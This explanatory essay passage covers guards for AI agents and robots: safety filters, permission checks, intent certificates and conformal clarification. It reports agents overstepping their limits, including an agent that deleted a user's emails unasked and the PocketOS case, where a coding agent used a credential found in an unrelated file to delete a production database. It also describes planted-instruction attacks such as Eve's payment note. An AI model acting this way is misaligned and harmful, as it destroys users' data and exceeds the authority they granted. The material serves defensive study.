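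In one simulated task, the robot had to put a block in a target area without touching certain objects, such as a milk box. Without the filter, it always placed the block but hit a forbidden object in 76% of runs. With the filter, collisions fell to 46% and successful placements fell to 40%. In a wiping task, the filter reduced collisions only from 84% to 72%, and the robot removed about 6% of the dirt instead of 62%. That is a poor trade, and the researchers state that their filter offers no guarantees.

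Their block-stacking task gave more encouraging results. The robot's controller always reached for the nearest block, and the researchers arranged the blocks so that the nearest one was always wrong. The constraint named the right one, for example "grasp the red cube". Without the filter, the robot never followed the order. With it, the robot grasped only the right blocks in 80% of three-block runs and finished the stack in 52%. So a filter can correct a wrong target if somebody puts the right one into its instructions.

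The result depends on the instructions matching the scene. In one variation, the text asked for a cube of a certain color when the only object of that color was a cylinder. The robot picked objects of the right color in 64% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues note that whether a filter should refuse here or accept the closest match depends on the user's intent. The filter has no way to find that out, though asking the user would settle it.

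They also tested whether general vision-language models could detect from a single pair of camera images that a robot had broken a constraint. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best overall accuracy. It recognized 95.2% of the harmless scenes but also passed 43.6% of the violations, so a pass from this model multiplies the odds that a scene is harmless by 0.952 / 0.436, or about 2.2. Several smaller models classified nearly every scene as harmless, so a pass from one of them is almost no evidence that a scene is harmless. Newer models may do better, but a team should measure both error rates on its own robot before using a model this way.

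### SafeGate: checking the command before planning

The filters above act while the robot is moving. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which examines a spoken or written command before the robot plans anything. It can authorize the command, reject it, or defer, which usually means asking a person for missing information.

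A language model reads the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person being served and a list of the robot's abilities. It looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for dangerous consequences after the task is over. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, then applies fixed rules to reach a decision. It rejects the command if there is a severe hazard that nobody can prevent. It defers if a hazard has no template or a safety-critical fact is missing.

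If SafeGate authorizes the command, it assembles a contract for the task. The contract lists conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions under which the robot must stop immediately. An automated solver checks the plan against the contract, and a monitor checks it again while the robot works.

The table below compares SafeGate with four alternatives on 230 commands. SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that check commands or plans against constraints. The last two rows show language models given only a suitable prompt.

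| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |

SafeGate's first two figures are impressive, although the researchers wrote both the benchmark and the first set of templates. The third is a weakness, because SafeGate decided on more than 70% of the ambiguous commands without asking anyone. GPT-4o alone asked far more often, but it also questioned nearly half of the safe commands, which would soon annoy a nurse.

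SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous commands in a separate simulation, while RoboGuard allowed 28 of them. Every command in that test was hazardous, so a system that blocked everything would have scored just as well. The paper defines a measure of completed tasks but reports no results for it.

SafeGate might catch some wrong deliveries. If the scene description includes an allergy, the language model may flag the medicine as dangerous for the patient in bed 6. But if the robot takes a newspaper to the wrong bed, there is no similar danger to flag. The contract would not catch this mistake either, because its conditions come from the hazards and none requires the item to arrive at the right place. By the paper's definitions, a plan with no steps satisfies the contract as long as the robot starts in a safe state.

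### When the filter overrides a person

When the command comes from a human operator instead of a planner, staying close to it makes more sense, because what a person does with the controls is direct evidence of what she wants to do. But the filter may still stop her from doing it.

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) studied safety filters with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One group drove without help. A second group had a last-resort filter, which does nothing until the car is about to leave the safe set, then takes over completely, ignoring the steering wheel and pedals. A third group had a filter that makes the smallest change to the driver's input that keeps the car safe. Both filters used the same learned estimate of safety and showed arrows on the screen whenever they changed the driver's input.

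The smallest-change filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter (30.3% of driving time compared with 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305 on the researchers' scale). Drivers with the last-resort filter felt less in control than they had in an earlier session without it. Drivers with the smallest-change filter felt significantly more in control than the last-resort group, and their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of unaided drivers. They were also more satisfied than both other groups and left the track less often than the unaided drivers.

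Most of these interventions were probably welcome. A beginner who brakes too late for a sharp bend wants to stay on the track, and the filter's correction helps her do that. An experienced driver may brake just as late on purpose, accepting the risk in order to overtake. If the two cars are in the same state and the drivers press the pedals identically, the filter makes the same correction for both. Oh and colleagues deliberately left out any explicit model of the driver's intentions, and they acknowledge that their filter is not meant to improve racing performance.

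An unwanted correction can do more harm on a hospital ward than in a simulated race, where it loses the driver a place. Suppose a nurse tries to steer a robot to within 0.1 m of the wall so that a stretcher can pass, but the filter stops it at 0.2 m and the robot blocks the corridor. The designer chose that margin for ordinary days, and the nurse has a good reason to go below it. A display like the researchers' arrows would at least show her that the filter is holding the robot back, so she would not waste time looking for a fault. Before the robot goes into service, someone also has to decide whether she may reduce the margin herself, and by how much.

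## Permission checks: the same action with and without authority

Whether a nurse may reduce a robot's safety margin depends on her role in the hospital. A permission check takes that role into account, while a safety filter does not. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that in an ordinary system, a caller asks to perform an action on a resource, and the check determines whether to allow it.

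Suppose the online shop keeps its old invoices in a file called `invoices_2019.zip`. The developer may read and delete the file, while the bookkeeper may only read it. Each has an agent that works under her account, and both agents send a command to delete the file. Checking the command's format, or whether the file exists, produces the same result for both agents. The permission check also depends on which account sent the command, so it passes the developer's command and rejects the bookkeeper's.

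But the permission check cannot distinguish between two requests from the developer herself. If she asks her agent to delete the invoices, the command should run. If she only asks how much space they take up, and the agent decides to delete them because the file is so large, it sends the same command from the same account under the same grant. By the same-inputs argument, the check has to treat the two commands alike. The grant allows her to delete the file whenever she chooses, but it doesn't record whether she has chosen to delete it today.

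*Faramesh* (2026) describes a permission system designed to give such identical verdicts. It converts each action to a standard form, so that the same action under the same policy and in the same state always gets the same answer. This lets auditors rerun an old decision. The paper does not evaluate whether the policy is correct.

### Agents that go beyond the request

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Emily checks and finds she has lost nothing important. The agent could delete messages through her account, but she had asked only for suggestions.

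The researchers collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instruction, and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task comes with a list of actions the user did not authorize. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there under the user's name. The test environment deliberately left the unauthorized actions possible, so only the agent's judgment could prevent them.

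Agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The rate was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing the task did not show that the agent had followed its instruction. More than a third of the violations came from tasks in which the unauthorized action did no direct harm to safety or privacy. A guard that checks only for harm would probably miss most of those violations.

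In 87 pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their instructions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under pressure from attackers (17.6%).

The overall rate of 19.2% does not predict the rate in everyday work, because the researchers started from known failures and put pressure on the agent in every task. It could also be too low for these tasks, because it counts only the unauthorized actions that were on the list. The rate was 14.0% for agents that asked the user a question before finishing and 21.6% for those that didn't. That may be partly because agents that ask questions are more careful in other ways.

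### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse authority when it works for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it a license to write to files there. The file `(SYSX)BILL`, in the same directory, held the company's billing records.

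A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX. This destroyed the billing records. The customer's own rights did not cover that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the customer who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using. It should have used the license for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output. A confused deputy is a program in this position, which uses its own authority for a purpose the authority's owner never approved.

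The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could not refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, because some customers might have legitimate access to files there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy instead recommends capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and authorize its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for his output. He could not supply one for the billing records because he would not have one.

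An AI agent is in a similar position whenever it reads text from one person while it holds another person's credentials. If a supplier's email contains an instruction to change the bank details on file, the shop's agent can carry it out with the developer's rights, even though the supplier has none. Capabilities help because they tie each use of authority to its source, but they do not establish that the action is wanted. If Hardy's customer had named his own half-finished program as the output file by mistake, he would have had the right to overwrite it, and the compiler would have destroyed his work.

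### Identical actions with different histories

If a permission check needs information beyond the caller, the action and the resource, a designer has to find out which extra information helps. A good test is a matched pair of cases in which the same action is authorized in one and not in the other. A guard can distinguish the two cases only by using something besides the action.

*Same Action, Different Justification*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies this test to irreversible actions such as payments, database changes and software deployments. Both actions in each pair use the same tool, target and parameters. They differ only in whether a verified chain of events connects the action to an authenticated user instruction requesting it. The paper compares five defenses on five families of pairs, with these results for three of them.

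| Guard | What it reads | Families separated |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword guard | The action | 0 of 5 |
| Language-model judge | The input and the action | 2 of 5 |
| Path-based gate | The user's intent, the action and trusted records of how the request led to it | 5 of 5 |

The model judge distinguished authorized from unauthorized actions in the two families where the input showed the user's intent. It scored 0% on the other three, which concerned ambiguous intent, delegated authority, and whether anyone could verify the chain of authority back to the user. In the last family, it mostly made the more dangerous mistake of allowing actions it should have blocked.

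A stronger model did not solve the problem. *Same Action, Different Justification* reports that three other judges also scored near zero on delegated authority and verifiability, while their results on ambiguous intent varied. This is what we would expect from the same-inputs argument.

The path-based gate checks that the chain is intact, that the action fits the user's intent, and that it falls within the authority the user delegated. This check typically takes a tenth of a millisecond. The gate's perfect score depends on the test's assumptions, above all that the records are true. In a real system, other software would have to create those records and protect them from the agent and from attackers.

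The paper also reports that the gate does not check the content passed along a valid chain or evaluate conditions. If the developer tells her agent to pay the attached invoice and someone has altered the account number on it, the chain from her instruction to the payment is still intact. The gate also could not establish whether the agent had followed an instruction such as "deploy this if the tests pass".

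### Eight guards with the same evidence

The gate in that experiment succeeded because it received information that the model judge lacked. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave every guard the deciding evidence and measured how well each one used it. Their benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, contains 50 operations, such as paying a refund, deploying software or updating a patient's care plan. Each operation appears in four contexts. Based on the evidence, the policy permits it in two and forbids it in the other two. For example, an employee may approve a $75 refund while she has delegated authority to approve refunds of up to $100, but not after someone revokes that authority.

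The request, including the amount and the recipient, does not change between contexts, so a guard that always allows or always blocks is wrong half the time. Three people with security experience labeled the 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186. The researchers kept ten operations for development and tested eight guards on the other 40, which gave 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts, using the formula for how much a pass changes the odds.

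| Guard | Lawful requests allowed | Forbidden requests allowed | No usable answer (of 160) | A pass multiplies the odds that a request is lawful by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 80 | 0 | 0 | No forbidden request passed |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 | 0 | No forbidden request passed |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 | 0 | 10.8 |
| NeMo self-check | 72 | 14 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 | 0 | 4.1 |
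| Nemotron | 76 | 58 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 | 0 | 1.1 |
| PolicyGuard | 46 | 47 | 67 | 1.0 |

Qwen3Guard, a control in this experiment, is a content-safety model that classifies text as safe or unsafe according to a fixed list of categories. It allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests. The text of a $75 refund request is harmless whether or not the employee may approve it. PolicyGuard did even worse, approving the request in all 93 of its usable answers and stopping one only when its output was unreadable.

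Together, the two experiments show that supplying the missing evidence makes it possible for a guard to distinguish the requests in each pair, but does not ensure that it will. Even with everything it needed, Qwen3.5-9B allowed six forbidden requests and rejected 15 lawful ones. NeMo's self-check, which ran on the same model with a different prompt, allowed 14 forbidden requests, so a guard's setup matters as well as its model.

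The two perfect scores did not carry over to a harder test, for which Jing and colleagues used 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that compute permissions from formal rules. Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests. Qwen3.5-27B made only 11 errors, and in one of them it let a user view a folder when he owned only a document inside it. The rule engines supplied the correct answers for this test. A company that already has its grants in formal rules should therefore let the engine decide, and use language models only for evidence written in ordinary prose.

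Running the two best guards in sequence was not clearly better. When Safeguard reviewed everything that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it caught the one wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests. Jing and colleagues warn that people who get too many false denials may turn off the guard or grant broader permissions.

A guard can also look stricter than it is. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to explain its decisions in a structured format, and no forbidden request got through. But 125 of its 160 answers were unreadable, and it correctly denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden requests. The rest were blocked only because the answers were unreadable, which also blocked most of the lawful requests. With a schema enforced during generation, every answer was readable, the number of lawful requests it allowed rose from 10 to 71, and still no forbidden request got through. But in three repeated runs with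 a different sampling setting, the guard with the schema allowed six, none and three forbidden requests.

A team that tests a permission guard therefore has to count how many permitted requests it allows as well as how many forbidden requests it blocks. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) uses a similar design for groups of agents. It runs the same task on the same object twice, once with a trusted permission and once with a trusted denial.

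In these tests, "lawful" means that the policy and the evidence allow the operation. Suppose the customer has since asked for a replacement lamp instead of the $75 refund. The employee's delegation is still active, so even a guard that makes no mistakes about permission would allow the refund.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. Its production database, which held its customers' live records, was deleted on April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, both published accounts of the deletion.

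In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before they reach customers. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage.

To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete data. The agent sent one request with the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier, and the deletion took nine seconds.

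The provider's account is the same on the main points. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's API authenticated the request and carried it out as it would for any script. In both accounts, nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

| Check | What it had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A `volumeDelete` request with a volume identifier | Pass |
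| Feasibility | An existing volume with that identifier | Pass |
| Permission | A valid token with access to the whole account | Pass |
| Confirmation by a person | The API did not ask for one | No check |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | A ban on destructive commands unless the user requests them | Nothing enforced the rule |

The first two results follow from the API having carried out the request. The permission check had little information even about who was acting. It could show that the sender held a valid token, but not that the sender was an agent or that PocketOS had made the token for managing domains.

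When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, so this is weak evidence of what happened. If the explanation is true, the agent made the same kind of mistake as the one that dropped `shop_live`. The request also had the weakness Hardy described, because the identifier designated the volume and a separate token supplied the authority. A capability for the staging volume could not have deleted the production volume, whatever the agent believed.

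The accounts conflict on whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. A token for the staging environment alone would have stopped the deletion. But PocketOS needed this token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the production system, a token for the production environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the volume. To prevent that, Railway would have had to limit the token by operation as well, which is one of the changes Crane asks for.

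Crane wrote the day after the deletion that his newest recoverable backup was three months old, but Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the backups still existed, but the deletion had made them look unavailable. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the recovery came two days after the deletion. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and the company has since added the same delay to its API. The delay gives users time to notice and reverse an unwanted deletion, but doesn't make one less likely.

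### Least privilege outside the model

The PocketOS case is a good argument for least privilege, because giving an agent only the authority it needs limits damage without any knowledge of what the user wants. Let G be the set of actions that the agent's credentials allow, and let L(a) be the loss if action a goes wrong. If software outside the model enforces G, one call can cost no more than

max L(a), over all a in G

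This limit is the same whether the agent misread its instructions, guessed, or followed an attacker. For example, if the shop's agent can issue refunds of up to €50, a single mistaken refund costs at most €50.

Enforcement has to be outside the model because models often choose more authority than they need. Li and Zhao cite a study of undefended models in which fewer than 15% of requests kept to least privilege from start to finish. They trace this partly to the design of tools. A broad tool that covers the whole account is easier to call because it may need no details, while a narrow tool usually requires some, such as which folder to search. A developer can avoid this by removing the broad tool or by having the system add the folder to each call.

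Li and Zhao recommend a monitor that compares each proposed action with the authority granted, then allows it, narrows it or refers it to a person. Several designs make these grants of authority more precise.

- *AgentCap* (2026) deals with agents that pass work to other agents. An agent can pass on part of its authority but never more than it has, and the system checks every link in the chain, including whether anyone has revoked it.
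- *APPA* (2026) ties an exceptional approval to one exact call. If the developer approves dropping `shop_test`, the agent cannot use that approval for `shop_live`, or use it a second time.
- UT Austin teaches that the strictness of a check should depend on the effect of the action, and suggests that two people approve the deletion of data.

None of this helps if the agent can find broader credentials elsewhere. Nobody at PocketOS gave the agent the domain token for its task, but the token was in a file the agent could read. In practice, G includes every action the agent could take with any credential it can reach. Someone who approves such a system should search the agent's environment for stored tokens, as well as read the list of permissions the team meant to grant.

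Least privilege also doesn't prevent unwanted actions that the agent has permission to take. An agent that handles cancellations needs the right to cancel paid orders, so it can cancel order 1042 when the customer asked about 1024. If Emily later lets her agent delete the messages it suggests deleting, the permission check will also pass deletions she hasn't requested. Removing the right would prevent those mistakes, but the agent could no longer do the job she wants done.

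The limit on loss also applies to one call at a time. An agent that may issue refunds of €50 can issue 400 mistaken ones and lose the shop €20,000. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) makes the more general point that a series of individually approved operations can produce an outcome that nobody authorized. A daily cap of €1,000 would reduce the loss from mistaken refunds, but it would also stop the agent when the shop recalls a faulty lamp and wants to refund everyone who bought it.

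## Adding a check that reads what the person wants

A fixed cap on refunds applies equally during a product recall and a run of mistakes. A check can tell the two apart by reading the developer's request. If she writes "refund everyone who bought the faulty lamp", 400 refunds in a day are what she wants. If she writes "refund Ana", she does not want a second refund.

An intent check uses evidence of this kind. A system can derive limits from the request before the agent acts, have a model compare each action with the request, or ask the person. Each adds an input that the other guards lack, so the same-inputs argument no longer rules out a correct verdict. These checks can still fail, since a guard may misuse the deciding evidence, as several did on AuthorizationPairs.

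### Deriving limits from the request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* describes a gateway, software that every tool call must pass through. The gateway turns each request into a short-lived record called an intent certificate, and it works in five steps.

1. The gateway takes the text of the user's own message. It leaves out attachments, web pages and earlier tool results, where an attacker may have planted instructions.
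2. A set of rules or a language model turns the message into a certificate. This lists the kinds of action the request covers, the records it concerns, limits on the effect, and an expiry time.
3. The gateway hides every tool that the certificate does not cover.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the arguments and the expected effect with the certificate.
5. It then denies the call, asks for clarification, saves a draft for review, works out the effect in advance, asks for confirmation, or executes the call.

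If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a schema guard accepts both 23.50 and 2350, but 2350 exceeds the limit in the certificate. A request with several stages needs several certificates. When the developer asks to see duplicate orders and then cancel the one she picks, the first certificate covers only reading. After she picks order 1024, the gateway issues a second certificate for cancelling that order, so a call to cancel order 1042 fails.

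A certificate C can only remove tools from V, the set that the agent's credentials already allow, so the set left under it, V_C, satisfies V_C ⊆ V. A bad certificate may hide a tool the user needs or leave one visible that she doesn't need, but it cannot give the agent a new right.

In 306 trials, three open-weight models wrote certificates and proposed calls. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system accepted 40 calls that went beyond the request. All 40 became drafts awaiting review, and none ran. The certificates may not be the reason none ran. In a separate comparison on 176 tasks, the same system without certificates also executed nothing unsafe, because it already held risky actions for review.

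Writing an accurate certificate was the hard part. The models identified the broad kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but identified the exact records in only 18% to 58%. In 24 of the 40 bad drafts, the agent had inflated the request and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to block the inflated request.

The system was also not very useful. It completed none of the 108 ordinary trials outright, though 36 ended in a reasonable draft. Another 67 failed because the model wrote a malformed call, which was not a fault in the certificate. The researchers later rescored the saved runs with stricter limits, which would have removed all 40 bad drafts but also cut the reasonable ones from 36 to 15.

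In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), whoever starts a session declares its objective, the resources and actions it may involve, and any resources that are off limits, so no model has to infer the limits during the task. Software outside the model enforces the declaration, which again can only narrow the agent's authority. Someone still has to write the declaration, and the experiments needed a parser with different keywords for each domain.

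To test the design, Muruaga inserted an attacker's call right after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker had taken over the model. Checking calls against the declared task cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of manipulations, such as adding a false calendar event, from 90.5% to 12.1%. The system also stopped every attempt to leak data in these tests, but mostly through a rule against risky combinations, such as reading confidential files and then sending email.

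Of the 18 attacks that got through, 14 used the same kind of action as the user's task. If the developer asks her agent to schedule a meeting, the declaration has to allow new calendar events, so it also allows one created by an attacker. An honest mistake can get through the same way if the declaration allows "cancel orders" without naming the order.

Enforcement reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the system denied them. That loss may be acceptable for requests that set precise limits, such as "refund Ana €40". "Tidy up the old orders" sets almost none, so the agent would complete fewer tasks with little added protection.

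### Having a model compare the action with the request

A model can instead judge each call as it comes. Gecko's helper model looked for implausible values in a call without relying on the user's request. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reads both the call and the request. It fills in five labels, and fixed rules, rather than the model, turn those labels into a verdict on whether the call may run.

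| Question for the model | Possible labels |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | Action, conversation |
| Is her goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve her goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, no |
| Does her request justify the arguments? | Yes, no |

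In the paper's example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While looking up the payment, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, telling it to send the money to her. If the agent tries to pay Eve, the model labels the goal as clear and the payment tool as serving it directly, but finds nothing in Alice's request that justifies using Eve's account. One rule denies any call with unjustified arguments. The agent receives the reason and can try again with Bob's account. The system also denies any call that matches no rule.

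Ma and colleagues tested this on 7,545 attack cases for each of two models, with each model serving as both agent and guard. The table includes the tasks on the software platform GitHub, which were more open-ended than most.

| Model | Measure | No guard | MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Attacks that succeeded | 26.5% | 0% |
| | All tasks completed | 62.4% | 50.1% |
| | GitHub tasks completed | 69.1% | 19.2% |
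| MiniMax-M2.7 | Attacks that succeeded | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| | All tasks completed | 62.8% | 53.9% |
| | GitHub tasks completed | 54.5% | 29.7% |

The 0.1% consists of six cases in which the agent only mentioned the attacker's text while rejecting it, so no attack ran on either model. The guard reduced task completion mainly on open-ended work. On four older sets of tasks, MiniMax completed 69.4% with the guard and 72.0% without it.

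Separating the labels from the verdict seems to help. When the same models gave a direct yes or no on a sample of cases, Qwen completed 12.8% of the tasks, compared with 29.3% under MetaPermit. An auditor can also inspect the labels, although Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed rules cannot check whether a label is correct.

The verdicts are less stable than "fixed rules" suggests. The researchers ran 50 queries 20 times each with identical inputs, and all 20 verdicts matched for only 42% of the queries, compared with 32% for the direct guard. On average, 90% of a query's runs agreed with its most common verdict. Since an agent that retries may eventually get a pass, a system should store each verdict and reuse it when the agent sends the same call in the same situation.

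These tests covered planted instructions but not honest misunderstandings. A careful comparison can catch Eve's account number because it isn't part of Alice's request. But if the developer asks for "the old test database" and the agent confuses two plausible names, a guard running on the same model may well confuse them too. A guard running on a different model might make different mistakes, but this needs to be measured.

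*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), later published as *TAI3*, presents a way to look for honest misunderstandings before launch. For each argument of a tool, the method sorts possible requests into valid, invalid and underspecified. The agent should carry out a valid request, reject or warn about an invalid one, and ask for the missing information in an underspecified one.

In one example, a user asks an agent to give a guest access to a smart lock every week. The tool has no weekly option, so the agent grants permanent access. Another user asks for guest access "tomorrow" without giving a time, and the agent grants it for the whole day. Both calls are well-formed, and the lock can execute them.

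The method starts with a simple request in each category and has a language model rephrase it without changing its meaning. A small model then ranks the new versions by how likely they are to confuse an agent, and the researchers try the highest-ranked ones. With up to five attempts per category, they found at least one error in 45.5% to 85.4% of categories, depending on the agent's model, the domain and the type of request.

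This is not an everyday error rate, because the three models were small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025 and the search favored confusing wording. If the attempts were independent, a 60% chance of finding an error in five of them would correspond to about 17% per attempt. A language model decided whether each rephrasing kept its meaning, so some "errors" may be sensible answers to a changed request. Still, a team can use the method to learn which arguments its own agent tends to guess, and then make the agent ask about those.

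### Asking when more than one reading remains

A system that asks about everything is tiresome, and one that relies on a model's confidence may not ask when it should. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The paper's system, KnowNo, was an early use of the method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

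A language model proposes several next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To decide which options to keep, the designer needs a calibration set of N earlier requests with known right answers. For each one, the score is

κ = 1 − (the model's probability for the right answer)

The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate ε, sorts the scores from low to high, and takes the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is q, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks.

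Suppose the hospital robot has 19 calibration requests and a failure rate of 10%. The position is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the 18th score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. The nurse asks it to take medicine to "the bed by the window", and the model gives bed 4 a probability of 0.55, bed 6 a probability of 0.35, and everything else 0.10. Both beds remain, so the robot asks which one the nurse means. If the 18th score had been 0.6, the cutoff would have been 0.4, and the robot would have gone to bed 4 without asking.

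The method works even if the model's probabilities are poor. If the new request comes from the same mix as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the robot keeps the right option. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general condition that the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability.

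The guarantee holds only on average over requests, so a 10% failure rate could consist mostly of mistakes about medicine, with almost none about newspapers. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the model's description of the scene includes the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The results show a difference between choosing a step and carrying it out.

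| Test on a real robot | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question | Completed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Kitchen tasks | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

The plans met their targets, but the robot often asked questions. Ren and colleagues had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions would ask fewer. A weaker model can still meet the target by asking more often. GPT-3.5 asked in 86% of cases in the kitchen tasks, which were run without the physical robot.

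Several later systems ask fewer or better questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) had the planner reason about whether an instruction was ambiguous, and found that KnowNo asked unnecessary questions much more often than this planner did. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tuned the planner so that fewer options remained, which also reduced requests for help. *Conf-Gen* (2026) applied a conformal guarantee to a chatbot, ensuring with a chosen probability that it has asked enough questions before it answers. Raising that probability means the chatbot has to ask more.

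*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The system predicts what several candidate movements would do and has a model compare the outcomes with the instruction. It acts if one outcome remains and asks for clarification if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests help with the movement itself, because clearer wording would not help a robot that cannot fit the block into the hole. In ambiguous cases, the system performed 30% better with calibration than without it.

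Calibration can go out of date. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that a conformal guarantee does not strictly hold after changes in the environment, the operator's behavior, the hardware or the sensors. A hospital that adds a ward, or a shop that renames its databases, should collect new calibration cases.

The person also has to be able to answer the question. The system in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) asks the question that removes the most uncertainty. With four equally likely cups, the uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A question about color gains 1 bit if two cups are red and two are white. A question about the printed text gains 2 bits if every cup has different text, which is enough to identify the cup. The system would therefore ask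 about the text, even though the user may not remember it. Only when two questions are equally informative does it prefer the feature that people in a survey of 1,200 found easier to remember. It identified the right object in 88.5% of cases.

Models do not always ask for clarification on their own. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimate how well they understand vague commands. In its user study, asking first gave results closer to what people intended.

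### What an approval should show

An approval prompt asks a person about one proposed action, and the same-inputs argument applies to her too. If the screen reads "The agent wants to run a database command. Allow?" for both `shop_test` and `shop_live`, she can't tell which database the command will run on. She has to rely on what she remembers asking for and hope that the agent understood.

A useful approval screen shows the request, the exact command, the target in terms she recognizes, and the effect. For `shop_live`, the target and effect might be "customer orders, last changed two minutes ago, deletion permanent". The system should get these details from the server, not from the agent.

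The approval should then cover only what was on the screen. Like *APPA*, Muruaga's system ties each approval to one exact call, and in tests it blocked attempts to reuse an approval with other parameters.

Asking for more approvals does not always make an agent safer. Bhatia and Neuman warn that frequent requests for confirmation train people to approve without thinking, a problem security researchers call warning fatigue. They cite a large field study of browser warnings and a brain-imaging study of how people get used to repeated ones. Both studies predate today's agents. They make the risk credible, but they do not show how often developers approve database commands without reading them.

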